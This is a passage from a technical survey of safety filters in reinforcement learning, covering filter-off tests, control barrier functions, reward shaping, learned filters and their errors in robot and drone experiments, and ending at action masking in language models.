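| Penalty only | 5.1% | 1,016 |
| Both | 0.6% | 966 |

The penalty prevented most unsafe actions, and the gradient steps corrected most of the rest. Without the penalty, the steps often failed because the policy's proposals were too far from safe. Each step can change an action component by at most 0.05, so 20 steps can reduce a full-strength command of 1 to 0 but can't reverse it. A projection has no such limit. A filter that uses gradient steps therefore relies partly on a penalty to keep proposals close to the safe set. The extra steps also made each decision take five times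 as long, about 2.5 milliseconds, which still allows 400 decisions a second.

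## Testing whether the policy has learned the constraint

A filter-off test compares a trained policy's safety and success with and without its safety filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran this test on 880 trained policies in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They call a policy dependent on the filter if its return and success fall sharply without it, and independent if both stay about the same.

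The test is necessary because the filter's guarantee covers only the executed action. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) states that this guarantee does not extend to the unfiltered policy.

### A test procedure

The test belongs in a simulator, at least at first.

1. Freeze the policy and choose a set of start states. Run the policy from each one with the filter on, and log the state, the raw action and the executed action at every step.
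2. From the log, compute the intervention rate, the mean correction and the largest correction, separately for each constraint.
3. Run the policy from the same start states with the filter off, and count violations and successes separately.
4. Repeat both runs under shifted conditions, such as more obstacles, a heavier load or start states close to the safety boundary.
5. Do all of this for several training seeds, and also for a policy trained without a filter.

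A test should choose actions from a stochastic policy the same way deployment will. Yang and colleagues, for example, execute the mean of the action distribution in deployment. The mean may be safe even when many sampled actions are not.

The number of episodes limits what a collision-free test can prove. If 300 independent episodes pass without a collision, then at 95% confidence the true collision rate could still be as high as 1%.

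The CBF condition gives a further measure that needs no solver. Gadipudi and colleagues compute how far a raw action $v$ breaks the condition $a \cdot v \ge b$:

$$\nu = \max(0,\ b - a\cdot v)$$

If a velocity-controlled robot starts with $h \ge 0$, and the amount $\nu$ by which its policy exceeds the limit never rises above $\bar\nu$ along the unfiltered path, then $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy that never exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 m/s gets at most 0.1 metres past the boundary, so a safety margin of 0.1 metres would absorb the error. The bound depends on $\nu$ at the states the policy reaches without the filter, and a log recorded with the filter on may not include those states.

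### What each measure can hide

The intervention rate is the share of steps at which the raw action is outside the safe action set. The formula in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) amounts to

$$\text{IR} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\mathbb{1}(\text{raw action in } s \text{ is unsafe})\big]$$

where $d$ is the distribution of states that the policy visits with the filter on, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The rate ignores how unsafe the action was. A policy that drives safely everywhere except at one corner, where it heads straight for the wall, may need correction at only 1% of steps and still crash on every trip without the filter. Another policy may exceed the limit by 0.01 m/s at every step. Its intervention rate is 100%, but with $\alpha = 1$ it would end up at most a centimetre past the boundary.

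A high intervention rate can accompany good control. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) compares several policies that choose treatment for type 1 diabetes under the same filter. One policy kept patients in the target range 91% of the time and never below it, yet it had the highest intervention rate, 81%, because it operated right at a safety cap. A single rate for all constraints would hide how the policies differ on each one. The part of the filter that enforces a treatment budget intervened at 14% of this policy's steps, compared with 51% and 59% for two alternatives.

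Overly cautious policies score well on most of these measures. A robot that never leaves its starting point triggers no interventions, needs no corrections and causes no violations, so only its success rate shows the failure. Success rate alone is not enough either, because a simulator may let a robot continue to its goal after a collision.

Mean corrections and mean violations don't show the peaks that cause accidents. With the filter off, Gadipudi and colleagues measured a root-mean-square $\nu$ of 0.13 m/s for two policies. One policy collided in every episode and the other in 11% of them. Given their filter's margins, keeping $\nu$ below 0.225 m/s at every step would have ruled out collisions. Both averages are well below that value, so the collisions came from steps where $\nu$ exceeded it.

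Corrections that shrink during training are also weak evidence that the policy has learned the constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a drifting car's filter made large changes to the planned path early in training and small ones later. The policy may have learned the constraint, but it may instead have found a route on which the filter rarely matters. Gadipudi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing the current policy without the filter every 10,000 training steps. At first, the policy collided in almost every test episode, although the filtered training runs had no collisions.

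### CBF-RL: filter, reward or both

CBF-RL combines a closed-form CBF filter in the environment with an extra reward during training. Yang and colleagues tested each part separately on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among obstacles, with start, goal and obstacles placed at random. They trained each version with PPO for 1,500 steps in 4,096 parallel environments.

The extra reward is

$$r_{\text{CBF}} = 100\left[\max(a\cdot v - b,\ 0) + \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert v-\tilde v\rVert^2}{0.5^2}\Big) - 1\right]$$

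The exponential term penalises corrections, but only up to a maximum. For proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s towards the wall, it contributes −0.04, −0.63 and −1.00 before being multiplied by 100. The penalty grows steeply just past the limit but is almost the same at 2 m/s and 5 m/s, so a policy that has drifted far past the limit gets little guidance back towards it.

The other part of the reward doesn't match Yang and colleagues' statement that the reward penalises actions that activate the filter. As printed, this part is zero for unsafe proposals and positive for proposals that are safe by some margin. At the wall, it is 0.2 for approaching at 0.3 m/s and 0.5 for standing still. The version that Gadipudi and colleagues implemented has a minimum where the printed formula has a maximum, so it does penalise violations. Anyone who reuses the reward should check which version the code contains.

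The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained under the filter are indistinguishable when tested with it on, but their success rates differ by 54 percentage points when it is off. Most of the filter-off success comes from the reward, since adding the filter to training with the reward gained only 0.8 points, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The filter did prevent collisions during training and speed up convergence.

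Filter-only training ended 13 points below training with neither part. The filter-only policy never collided during training, so it couldn't learn from collisions as the policy trained with neither part did. If it proposed driving straight at an obstacle, the filter made the robot slide past. A policy that always heads for the goal and relies on the filter to steer around obstacles can therefore score close to 99% with the filter on, but without the filter it hits whatever is in the way. Action aliasing and the lack of collisions in the data probably both contribute, but this experiment can't separate their effects.

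Yang and colleagues also trained versions with random noise added to the robot's velocity, scaled to 20% of its top speed. For policies trained with both the filter and the reward, the success rate stayed at 99.0% with the filter on and fell from 92.7% to 91.7% with it off. For policies trained with the reward alone, it fell from 91.9% to 87.6%. Here the filter does seem to have improved the policy itself. But because the noise was present in training, the result doesn't show how well the policies handle disturbances they weren't trained on.

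The hardware trials used a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with no filter running. A camera located the obstacles, and the robot changed its velocity when the operator's command would have driven it into one. For stairs, the CBF was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot could sense the stairs only through its joints, but it climbed several flights indoors and outdoors. It went up and down steps 0.3 metres high, while a policy trained without the CBF additions caught its feet and stumbled. These trials show that the behaviour can carry over from simulation to a real robot. They don't show whether the filter in training made a difference, because they have no success rates and don't include a reward-only policy.

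None of these policies received a gradient through the filter. The study separates the effect of the reward from that of the filter, but it doesn't compare placing the filter in the policy with placing it in the environment. No published study appears to make that comparison with the filter turned off. Markgraf and colleagues counted interventions for both placements, but only while the filter was running. For A2C the answer follows from their lemma, because two runs that end with the same weights also behave the same without a filter. For TD3 and SAC the question is open.

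### Penalties and random seeds

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a policy with PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure-eight. They put the safety filter in the environment and penalized the square of its correction. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
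| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Anyone who tuned the weight with the filter on would have picked 1, and the resulting policy can barely fly without the filter. A weight of 10 reduces the return by less than 2% and removes the average drop, although results at that weight varied widely.

Even so, every policy violated the constraints when the filter was off, and larger weights only made violations less frequent. Equal returns therefore don't prove that a policy has learned the constraint. In this task, the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight path, so following the path closely meant leaving the area. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 222 without the filter and 200 with it, because the filter stopped them from earning reward by violating the constraints.

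Hamilton and colleagues used a fixed penalty for each intervention instead. Their tasks were controlling a pendulum and docking a spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions, which had to be done slowly. The table gives PPO's success rates with a filter that switches to a backup controller.

| Task | Penalty | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
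| Docking, 2D | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, 2D | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, 3D | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, 3D | yes | 89% | 92% |

Even the pendulum policies trained without a penalty didn't need the filter, as expected, since gentle, safe pushes earn the most reward in that task. In 2D docking, the penalty reduced reliance on the filter but didn't eliminate it. The unpenalised 3D policy's success rate barely changes when the filter is turned off, but only because the policy fails half the time anyway, which is a weakness of the test.

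Across the whole study, policies trained without a filter but with a penalty for actual violations were consistently among the best when run without a filter. That agrees with the 91.9% for reward-only training in CBF-RL. Among the filters, a backup controller with a precomputed safe set led to less reliance on the filter than filters that make minimal corrections. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this is because the backup controller intervenes only at the last moment, so the policy collects more varied data.

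They also conclude that reliance on the filter depends on the random seed, citing the large standard deviations. For success rates, these don't support the conclusion, because any list of passes and failures that averages 34% has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether every seed passes about a third of its episodes or about a third of the seeds pass all of theirs. To show that some policies rely on the filter and others don't, a study has to report each seed's results separately.

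### States the filter keeps out of the data

Gadipudi and colleagues come closest to separating action aliasing from missing data. They trained three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles, then removed the filter. One version used SAC with the filter in the environment, and another used implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL evaluates only the executed actions in the data and trains the policy to imitate the better ones, so it never assigns a value to an unsafe raw action.

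Further versions added distillation, which trains the policy to copy the filter. The training program places robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other, usually moving towards it, and mixes in states from the training data. It passes a simple goal-seeking controller's action through the filter and trains the policy to imitate the filtered action. The robots never carry out these actions, so training stays free of collisions.

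| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2% |

Collision rates are the share of episodes with a collision, and no policy trained with more than three robots. Replacing SAC with IQL removed most collisions in the familiar setting, which suggests that aliasing was the main problem there, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways. With sixteen robots, the SAC and IQL policies both collided in every episode. The data contained no crowded near-collisions, and choosing better among recorded actions can't make up for that. Distillation can supply the missing experience, but the resulting policy reaches somewhat fewer goals with three robots.

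The gains also held outside the simulator. The distilled policies flew small quadrotors in groups of three or five without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, the policy steered two drones together in a narrow opening, and they touched.

On the same three-robot task, Gadipudi and colleagues tested SAC with their version of the CBF-RL reward. Collisions fell from 98.3% to 44%, but the share of robots that reached their goal fell from 100% to 11%. That share was just as low with the filter on, so the policy itself had become overly cautious. The choice of weight may have contributed, because they picked the one with the fewest collisions out of three. With a single robot, the reward worked about as well as Yang and colleagues reported, with at most 4% collisions and at least 97% of goals reached.

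### Withdrawing the filter gradually

Designers can also withdraw the filter gradually during training, rather than removing it only afterwards, so that the policy experiences the consequences of its own proposals while it can still learn from them. Suppose the filter is off at a random 5% of steps and a crash carries a penalty of 10. A proposal that would cause a crash then has an average penalty 0.5 higher than the safe action the filter replaces it with, so aliasing no longer hides the difference. But gradual withdrawal gives up the guarantee of safe training. If the policy needs correcting at 20 steps in a row, there is a 64% chance that the filter is off for at least one of them.

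In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) compare switching a filter off abruptly with applying it with a probability that falls over time. Their filter masks discrete choices. They conclude that a policy can learn to mimic the filter if it is removed slowly. They recommend gradual removal for overcautious filters, when entering a forbidden state is "unfortunate but not safety-critical".

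A fixed schedule doesn't depend on whether the policy is ready. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) instead ties the schedule to a small racing car's performance. Its "safety filter" ends the episode when the car points too far from the planned direction. It doesn't correct actions, but the same schedule would work for a filter that does. The permitted angle grows by a fixed amount after each completed lap and shrinks by the same amount each time the car leaves the track, so it can keep growing even if the car leaves the track almost as often as it completes a lap. If the angle grew by only a tenth as much as it shrank, the car would need more than ten completed laps per violation for the angle to keep growing.

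In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let a previously trained driving policy take over from a learner during lane changes when a safety cost exceeds a threshold, which adapts to the learner's recent safety record. Compared with a safety-constrained PPO baseline, the method cut the crash ratio by 75% and raised the average speed by 6.9%. The method also changes the critic's targets and the weighting of the data, so this comparison doesn't show how much gradually withdrawing the trained policy contributed.

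Any such schedule needs a signal that reflects the policy's own behaviour. A safety record that includes corrected steps may improve because the filter or teacher worked well, and the intervention rate may fall because the policy has become overly cautious. Short simulator tests with the filter off, scored on both violations and task success, avoid both problems.

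## When relying on the filter is acceptable

A policy that fails a filter-off test can still be the right one to deploy, provided the filter stays on. For this case, Oh and colleagues proved that the simplest setup, with the filter in the environment and no gradients through it, loses no performance in the long run. Their proof assumes an ideal filter. Real filters are often too restrictive or contain learned errors, and they sometimes operate in conditions they weren't designed for.

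### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which permits the whole safe action set and nothing else. Control engineers call such a filter least restrictive, because it intervenes only when it has to. The other assumptions are bounded rewards, an environment and filter that stay the same, and training episodes that all start in $\Omega^*$, where safety is still achievable. Three results follow:

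- The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in the environment, as long as it still explores enough.
- If the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible under the filter, then policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any policy can earn without risking failure.

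The proof of the last result compares two ways of planning one step ahead. Let $V(s)$ be an estimate of the best return from state $s$, and $s'$ the next state. With the filter in the environment, the planner picks the best raw action $v$. Without a filter, it picks the best action from the safe action set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$:

$$(T_{\Phi}V)(s) = \sup_{v}\ \big\{ r(s,\Phi(s,v)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,\Phi(s,v)]\big\}$$

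$$(T_{\text{safe}}V)(s) = \sup_{\tilde v\,\in\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,\tilde v) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,\tilde v]\big\}$$

As $v$ ranges over all possible actions, $\Phi(s,v)$ ranges over exactly the safe ones, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Both lines therefore maximize over the same set and give the same result. Each use of either step shrinks the gap between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so only one $V$ stays unchanged, and that is the best achievable return. For the robot at the wall, choosing the best raw speed between 0 and 5 m/s under a filter that caps it at 0.5 is the same as choosing the best speed between 0 and 0.5.

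This argument holds even if the safe set isn't convex or the filter doesn't pick the closest safe action, as when it hands over to a backup controller. It also doesn't use the filter's derivative. But the theorem doesn't cover how fast a particular algorithm learns or whether action aliasing leaves it stuck.

The theorem doesn't cover how the policy behaves without its filter, because an unsafe proposal counts as optimal whenever the filter turns it into the best safe action. Yang and colleagues trained a policy with a filter alone, and it reached its goal in 99% of tests with the filter and 39% without it, which is consistent with the theorem. The policy that Oh and colleagues call "agnostic" to the filter gets no information about the filter, but the filter still runs during training.

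### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested this in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A small car had to drive to a goal among four pillars, or follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square of walls. They trained the driving policy with SAC under two filters. Both filters override unsafe actions with a fallback policy, which they had already trained to keep the car out of danger.

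The value-based filter intervenes when a learned estimate of a state's safety drops below a threshold. The rollout-based filter simulates the car taking the proposed action and then following the fallback policy for up to 100 steps. It allows the action only if the car comes safely to a near standstill.

The car committed no violations in either task over five training seeds with the rollout-based filter. It committed some with the value-based filter, but fewer than under ordinary SAC or constrained policy optimisation, a method that limits violations on average. Both filters matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, training with the rollout-based filter was also faster and reached a clearly higher final return, probably because the car wasted less time hitting walls.

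That last result is a counterexample to an argument by Cao and colleagues. They reason that when a filter switches to a fallback controller, the executed action no longer depends on the raw one, so the policy learns little about avoiding the next intervention. Both of these filters switch to a fallback, but SAC still learned well.

The zero violations cover only the training of the driving policy. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, presumably with many crashes, while the driving policies trained for 100,000 and 150,000 steps. The rollout-based filter could also predict the car's motion with the same simulator the car was driving in, an advantage no physical robot has.

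### Adding the filter only after training

A policy trained without its safety filter never learns to plan around the filter's overrides, which can cause chattering when the two are used together. Suppose the filter lets a robot drive towards a wall until the last safe moment, then hands over to a backup controller that drives it away. As soon as the robot is clear of the wall, the policy takes over and drives towards it again. This cycle wastes time and strains the motors.

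Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the harm from this mismatch on their figure-eight task, both in simulation and on a real drone. Their filter predicts the drone's path several steps ahead and makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps a safe region reachable. They compared policies trained without the filter, which was added only afterward, with policies trained with the filter, a correction penalty and safe resets. A safe reset draws random start states until the filter can find a safe path from one.

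The table shows results with the filter on. The middle column covers policies trained without the filter but with a fixed penalty for each actual violation, and the last two columns use the weights that gave the highest return. The input change measures how abruptly the motor or steering commands vary, so a high value suggests chattering.

| | No filter or penalty in training | Violation penalty only | Filter, correction penalty and safe resets |
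|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: return (maximum 250) | 200 | 210 | 214 |
| Simulation: input change | 16.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Simulation: training steps with a violation | 83% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Real drone: return (maximum 375) | 264 | 312 | 316 |
| Real drone: input change | 237 | 144 | 200 |
| Real drone: training steps with a violation | 48% | 14% | 6% |

Training with the filter raised the return by 7% in simulation, which is within the spread between runs, and by 20% on the real drone. Training with only the violation penalty achieved most of this gain and gave smoother flight. Much of the mismatch therefore came from policies that had never had a reason to avoid violations. Adding a filter after training did little harm to policies trained with the penalty.

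The penalty couldn't keep training safe. The few violations that remained under the filter came from softened constraints, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used so that the filter always had a solution. Training with filtering and safe resets also passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training, but each step took about five times as long in the fast simulator, so it needed roughly twice the computing time. The saving in steps would matter more on a physical drone, where flying time is the bottleneck.

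Testing each change separately showed that filtering prevented the most violations during training, while safe resets sped up learning and raised the return. Correction penalties made the flight smoother. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced the input change from 200 to 154 on the real drone and lowered the return by 3%.

Sometimes a filter added after training is the only practical choice, for example when the policy is a large pretrained model. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) put a filter on policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The filter, which checks actions in an exact simulator, raised the share of safe episodes by 12 to 31 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. For one policy on three of the benchmarks, task success changed by less than three points. But that policy rarely succeeded at two of the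 three tasks in one benchmark even without the filter, so the filter could not have lowered its success on those tasks by much.

Filter corrections can also move a robot into states its training demonstrations never covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) recommends collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the policy can finish the task from more states. Demonstrating exactly the states a filter will cause is generally infeasible, because those states depend on the policy, the filter and the environment together.

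Another option is to fit the filter to the policy. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) freezes a robot hand's finished policy and trains a second network to correct it, which takes about four hours of training. It adds random noise to the policy's actions so that the second network trains on a wider range of them.

### Two systems trained on task reward alone

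*FAITH* applies the theorem to a learned filter. It trains the task policy with PPO on the task reward, with no correction penalty. No gradient from the task reward reaches the filter, so the reward can't train the filter to become more lenient. The filter learns from a safety critic that predicts the worst violation that will follow an action.

In one test, a simulated humanoid had to follow walking commands without entering protected areas. With a filter, it stayed out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80% without one, and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. In another test, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. It stayed out of the protected area in 85% of runs, but its return was lower than that of the alternatives because it often fell away from the area instead of keeping its balance.

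*FAITH* also tests a version whose policy was trained without the filter, which was added only at deployment. On the circling-car task, this version had a return of 9.0 and 98% of its episodes were safe, compared with 19.2 and 100% for the full method. These figures come from three training seeds per method, with the safest of three late checkpoints chosen for each, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

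*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to competitive games. Two four-legged robots try to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a Nash equilibrium, neither robot can do better by changing only its own policy. The paper proves that if two policies are in equilibrium under perfect filters, the executed policies are in equilibrium among all safe policies. Any better safe alternative would also have been available in training, because the filter would have left it unchanged. The result doesn't cover opponents that ignore safety, although the tests included some.

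The policies trained with the learned filter in the environment. They earned reward for reaching the line and, early on, for walking well. The table compares them with policies whose training episodes ended at the first violation and which were tested with and without the same filter. In the second game, one robot attacks and the other defends.

| | Wins, equal roles | Safe games, equal roles | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
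|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Trained and used without filter | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Filter added after training | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |

In the attack-and-defence game, adding the filter after training lowered these policies' win rate by 22 points and didn't make them safer. Other baselines did become safer, including one that went from 47% to 71% safe games. The proposed explanation is that the policies kept choosing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter constantly interrupted them. In hardware trials against a human opponent, the robot trained with the filter succeeded in 7 of 10 trials in each role, more than any rival. The rivals ran without a filter, so these trials don't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of running with one.

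### When the filter is too cautious

Suppose a filter permits only safe actions but also blocks some safe ones. The proof still works if we replace the full set of safe actions with the set the filter permits. The policy then earns the best return possible within that smaller set, so any loss in return comes entirely from the safe actions the filter blocks. Training can't recover this loss, with or without gradients through the filter.

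*FAITH* shows how serious the drawbacks of relying on the filter can be. In a simple test, a point moves along a line and has to stay within one unit of the centre, although the reward is highest two units away. The policy sets the acceleration, which can't exceed 1. Some filters ignored this limit and capped the speed at a fixed multiple of the distance to the boundary. PPO trained a policy under each filter.

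| Filter during training and use | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact CBF | 100% | −219 |
| Speed at most 0.5 times the distance | 99.95% | −241 |
| Speed at most 3 times the distance | 0% | −187 |
| *FAITH* | 100% | −221 |
| *FAITH*, a quarter of the usual safety weight | 0.01% | −208 |

At half a unit from the boundary, the point can still stop in time from a speed of 1. The cautious filter allows only 0.25, which reduces reward without improving safety. The lenient filter allows 1.5, and at that speed the point needs more than a full unit to stop.

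If the filter is still learning, caution during training can also keep its risk estimates from improving. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of each action from the data that the policy collects. If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the permitted maximum is 20%, a cautious filter blocks it. The policy then never tries the action, so it never collects the data that would narrow the estimate. An optimistic filter allows the action, although the true risk may be above 20%.

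### When the filter has learned errors

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a critic only has to be good enough to guide the policy. A learned filter uses its critic directly to decide which actions to allow, so the critic's errors become safety errors. That is why Oh and colleagues' value-based filter let some violations through, and why, in *Turning Safety into Competence*, a filter that does well in training still leaves one game in ten unsafe. Whether a weaker version of that paper's theorem holds for imperfect filters is an open question.

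Training under a faulty filter can make the problem worse, because it reinforces any behavior that earns reward, including exploiting the filter's mistakes. Both leaky filters in the table above led to higher returns than the exact CBF, but almost no safe episodes. The reward lay outside the boundary, and PPO learned to reach it without any gradient through the filter. A return higher than a safe policy should be able to earn is therefore a warning sign. The effect depends on how much reward and safety conflict. On the circling-car task, the same reduction in *FAITH*'s safety weight still left 95% of episodes safe.

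A filter can exploit its own critic in the same way, by picking actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. *FAITH* counters this by sometimes letting its backup policy drive during training, so that the critic learns from the actions the filter may choose. Without those backup policy runs, the average share of safe episodes in the line test fell from 100% to 84%, with large differences between seeds.

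A margin is the usual protection against small errors. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) tightens the constraints before learning the filter, then relaxes the learned condition slightly so that it still has a solution. If a robot must stay half a metre from people, the filter might learn to keep it 0.6 metres away. But the margin has to exceed the largest error, which nobody knows exactly for a neural network.

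### Outside the filter's design range

Even an exact filter loses its guarantee when its model no longer matches the world. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) tested this with small simulated racing cars. The policy was trained on tracks with gentle corners and tested on tracks with sharp ones. The filter's model used normal tyre grip, but in half the tests the actual grip was about 40% lower. A permissive filter let the car use up 55% of its remaining safety clearance in one step, while a cautious filter let it use up 8%.

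| Filter | Crashes in 60 laps, normal grip | Crashes in 60 laps, low grip | Lap time, normal grip | Lap time, low grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | 23.6 s | none completed |
| Permissive | 0 | 10 | 30.4 s | 31.9 s |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 31.4 s | 31.3 s |
| Adaptive | 0 | 0 | 30.2 s | 30.8 s |

With normal grip, caution only made laps about 3% slower, but with low grip it prevented ten crashes. The least restrictive filter, which the theorem supports, therefore has the smallest safety margin when its model is wrong. This matters most for a policy that relies on the filter, because such a policy spends much of its time at the filter's limit.

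The adaptive filter becomes more restrictive when a second network rates the car's sensor readings as unfamiliar. That network can't detect low grip, but it helped because the sharp corners where grip ran out were also unfamiliar. On a wet but familiar straight, the filter would presumably stay permissive.

Learned filters have no sharply defined design range, so their failures are harder to foresee. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot's filter was trained on one kind of sweets bag to prevent spills. In a test with a different brand, it began to intervene before the sweets spilled but couldn't prevent the spill. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that such a filter may act randomly or overconfidently in unfamiliar states, or even increase the danger. It proposes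 a check that detects when the filter has failed and stops the robot.

### Replacing the filter after training

If engineers replace one valid filter with another, the system stays safe as long as it starts in a state the new filter can handle, because a valid filter keeps the system safe whatever the policy proposes. Only the return is at risk. The policy has learned to work with the old filter's corrections, so the new filter may override it repeatedly, as a filter added after training would.

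Small changes to the filter after training can be harmless or even useful. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a filter that minimises only the current correction, then deployed one that also accounts for the next predicted correction. This reduced chattering for every policy they tested. For larger changes, a quick first check is to pass the logged raw actions from old runs through both filters. If the executed actions rarely differ, the policy will probably still work with the new filter.

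Otherwise, it is safer to retrain the policy under the new filter. This doesn't require a new filter for each policy. When *FAITH* trained a new policy under its finished filter and kept that filter fixed, the circling car earned 18.5 instead of 19.2 and remained safe in every episode. The convergence theorem assumes that the filter doesn't change over time. Brorholt and colleagues' method keeps updating the filter during training, so the theorem can apply only once the updates stop.

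### Gradients through a learned filter

PPO exploited *FAITH*'s leaky filters without differentiating them, so keeping gradients out of the filter is no protection in itself. Passing gradients through a learned filter could still make exploitation easier, because a network can have small errors in its output and large errors in its derivative. Suppose a learned filter should cap the robot's speed at 0.5 m/s, but its output has a slight ripple for faster proposals:

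$$\tilde v = 0.5 + 0.01\sin(100\,v)$$

The executed speed is always within 0.01 m/s of the correct value, but its derivative is $\cos(100v)$, which varies between −1 and 1 where the correct value is 0. If the reward increases with speed, a gradient through this filter moves the proposed speed to the nearest peak of the ripple.

A policy that learns from random samples averages over the ripple. If the samples have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the slope is multiplied by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$, which is 0.61 for $\sigma = 0.01$ and nearly zero for $\sigma = 0.1$. Sampling therefore misses narrow errors that an exact gradient follows. Both methods can exploit broad errors, such as a speed limit that is far too high.

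No published experiment appears to compare the two methods on the same learned safety filter. The nearest evidence comes from other learned models:

- *ReDiF* (2025) trains image generators against a learned quality score. It argues that direct backpropagation follows the score's gradient even where this raises the score without improving the image. Policy optimisation follows that gradient only on average, smoothed by noise, but "is not immune".
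- *Imagined Value Gradients* (2019) trains policies with gradients through a learned model of the environment. It describes the exploitation of model errors as a well-known problem and limits it by keeping each new policy close to an earlier one.
- *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which even negligible model errors reverse the sign of the policy gradient, so that training moves the policy in the wrong direction. Correcting the model with data from the current policy made the gradient much more reliable.

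*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, however, cites earlier work in which a learned approximation of the safe set supplied useful gradients. Those gradients were used to make the policy's own actions safer. The gradients of a task reward passed through a learned filter do not serve that purpose, and they push the policy towards any filter error that increases the reward. Anyone who trains this way can test for exploitation by checking a sample of executed actions with an independent method, such as a simulated rollout, and tracking whether more of them fail as training continues.

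## Masked actions and constrained decoding in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a fixed list. Its filter can therefore be a mask, which rules out some tokens before the model chooses. Policies for games with a fixed list of moves also use masks.

### The mask and its gradient

The network gives every token $x$ a score $z_x$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p(x) = e^{z_x}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If $S$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(S)$ their total probability, the masked distribution is

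$$p_S(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(S)} \ \text{ for } x \text{ in } S, \qquad p_S(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Programs usually produce it by replacing the forbidden scores with a huge negative number before the softmax.

Training changes the scores along the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. For a chosen token $y$, this gradient is $\mathbf{1}_y - p_S$ through the mask and $\mathbf{1}_y - p$ without it, where $\mathbf{1}_y$ is the vector with a 1 at $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The table gives both gradients for a case with one forbidden and two legal tokens, where the model chooses the first legal one.

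| | Forbidden token | First legal token | Second legal token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability after masking | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Gradient through the mask | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Gradient without the mask | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

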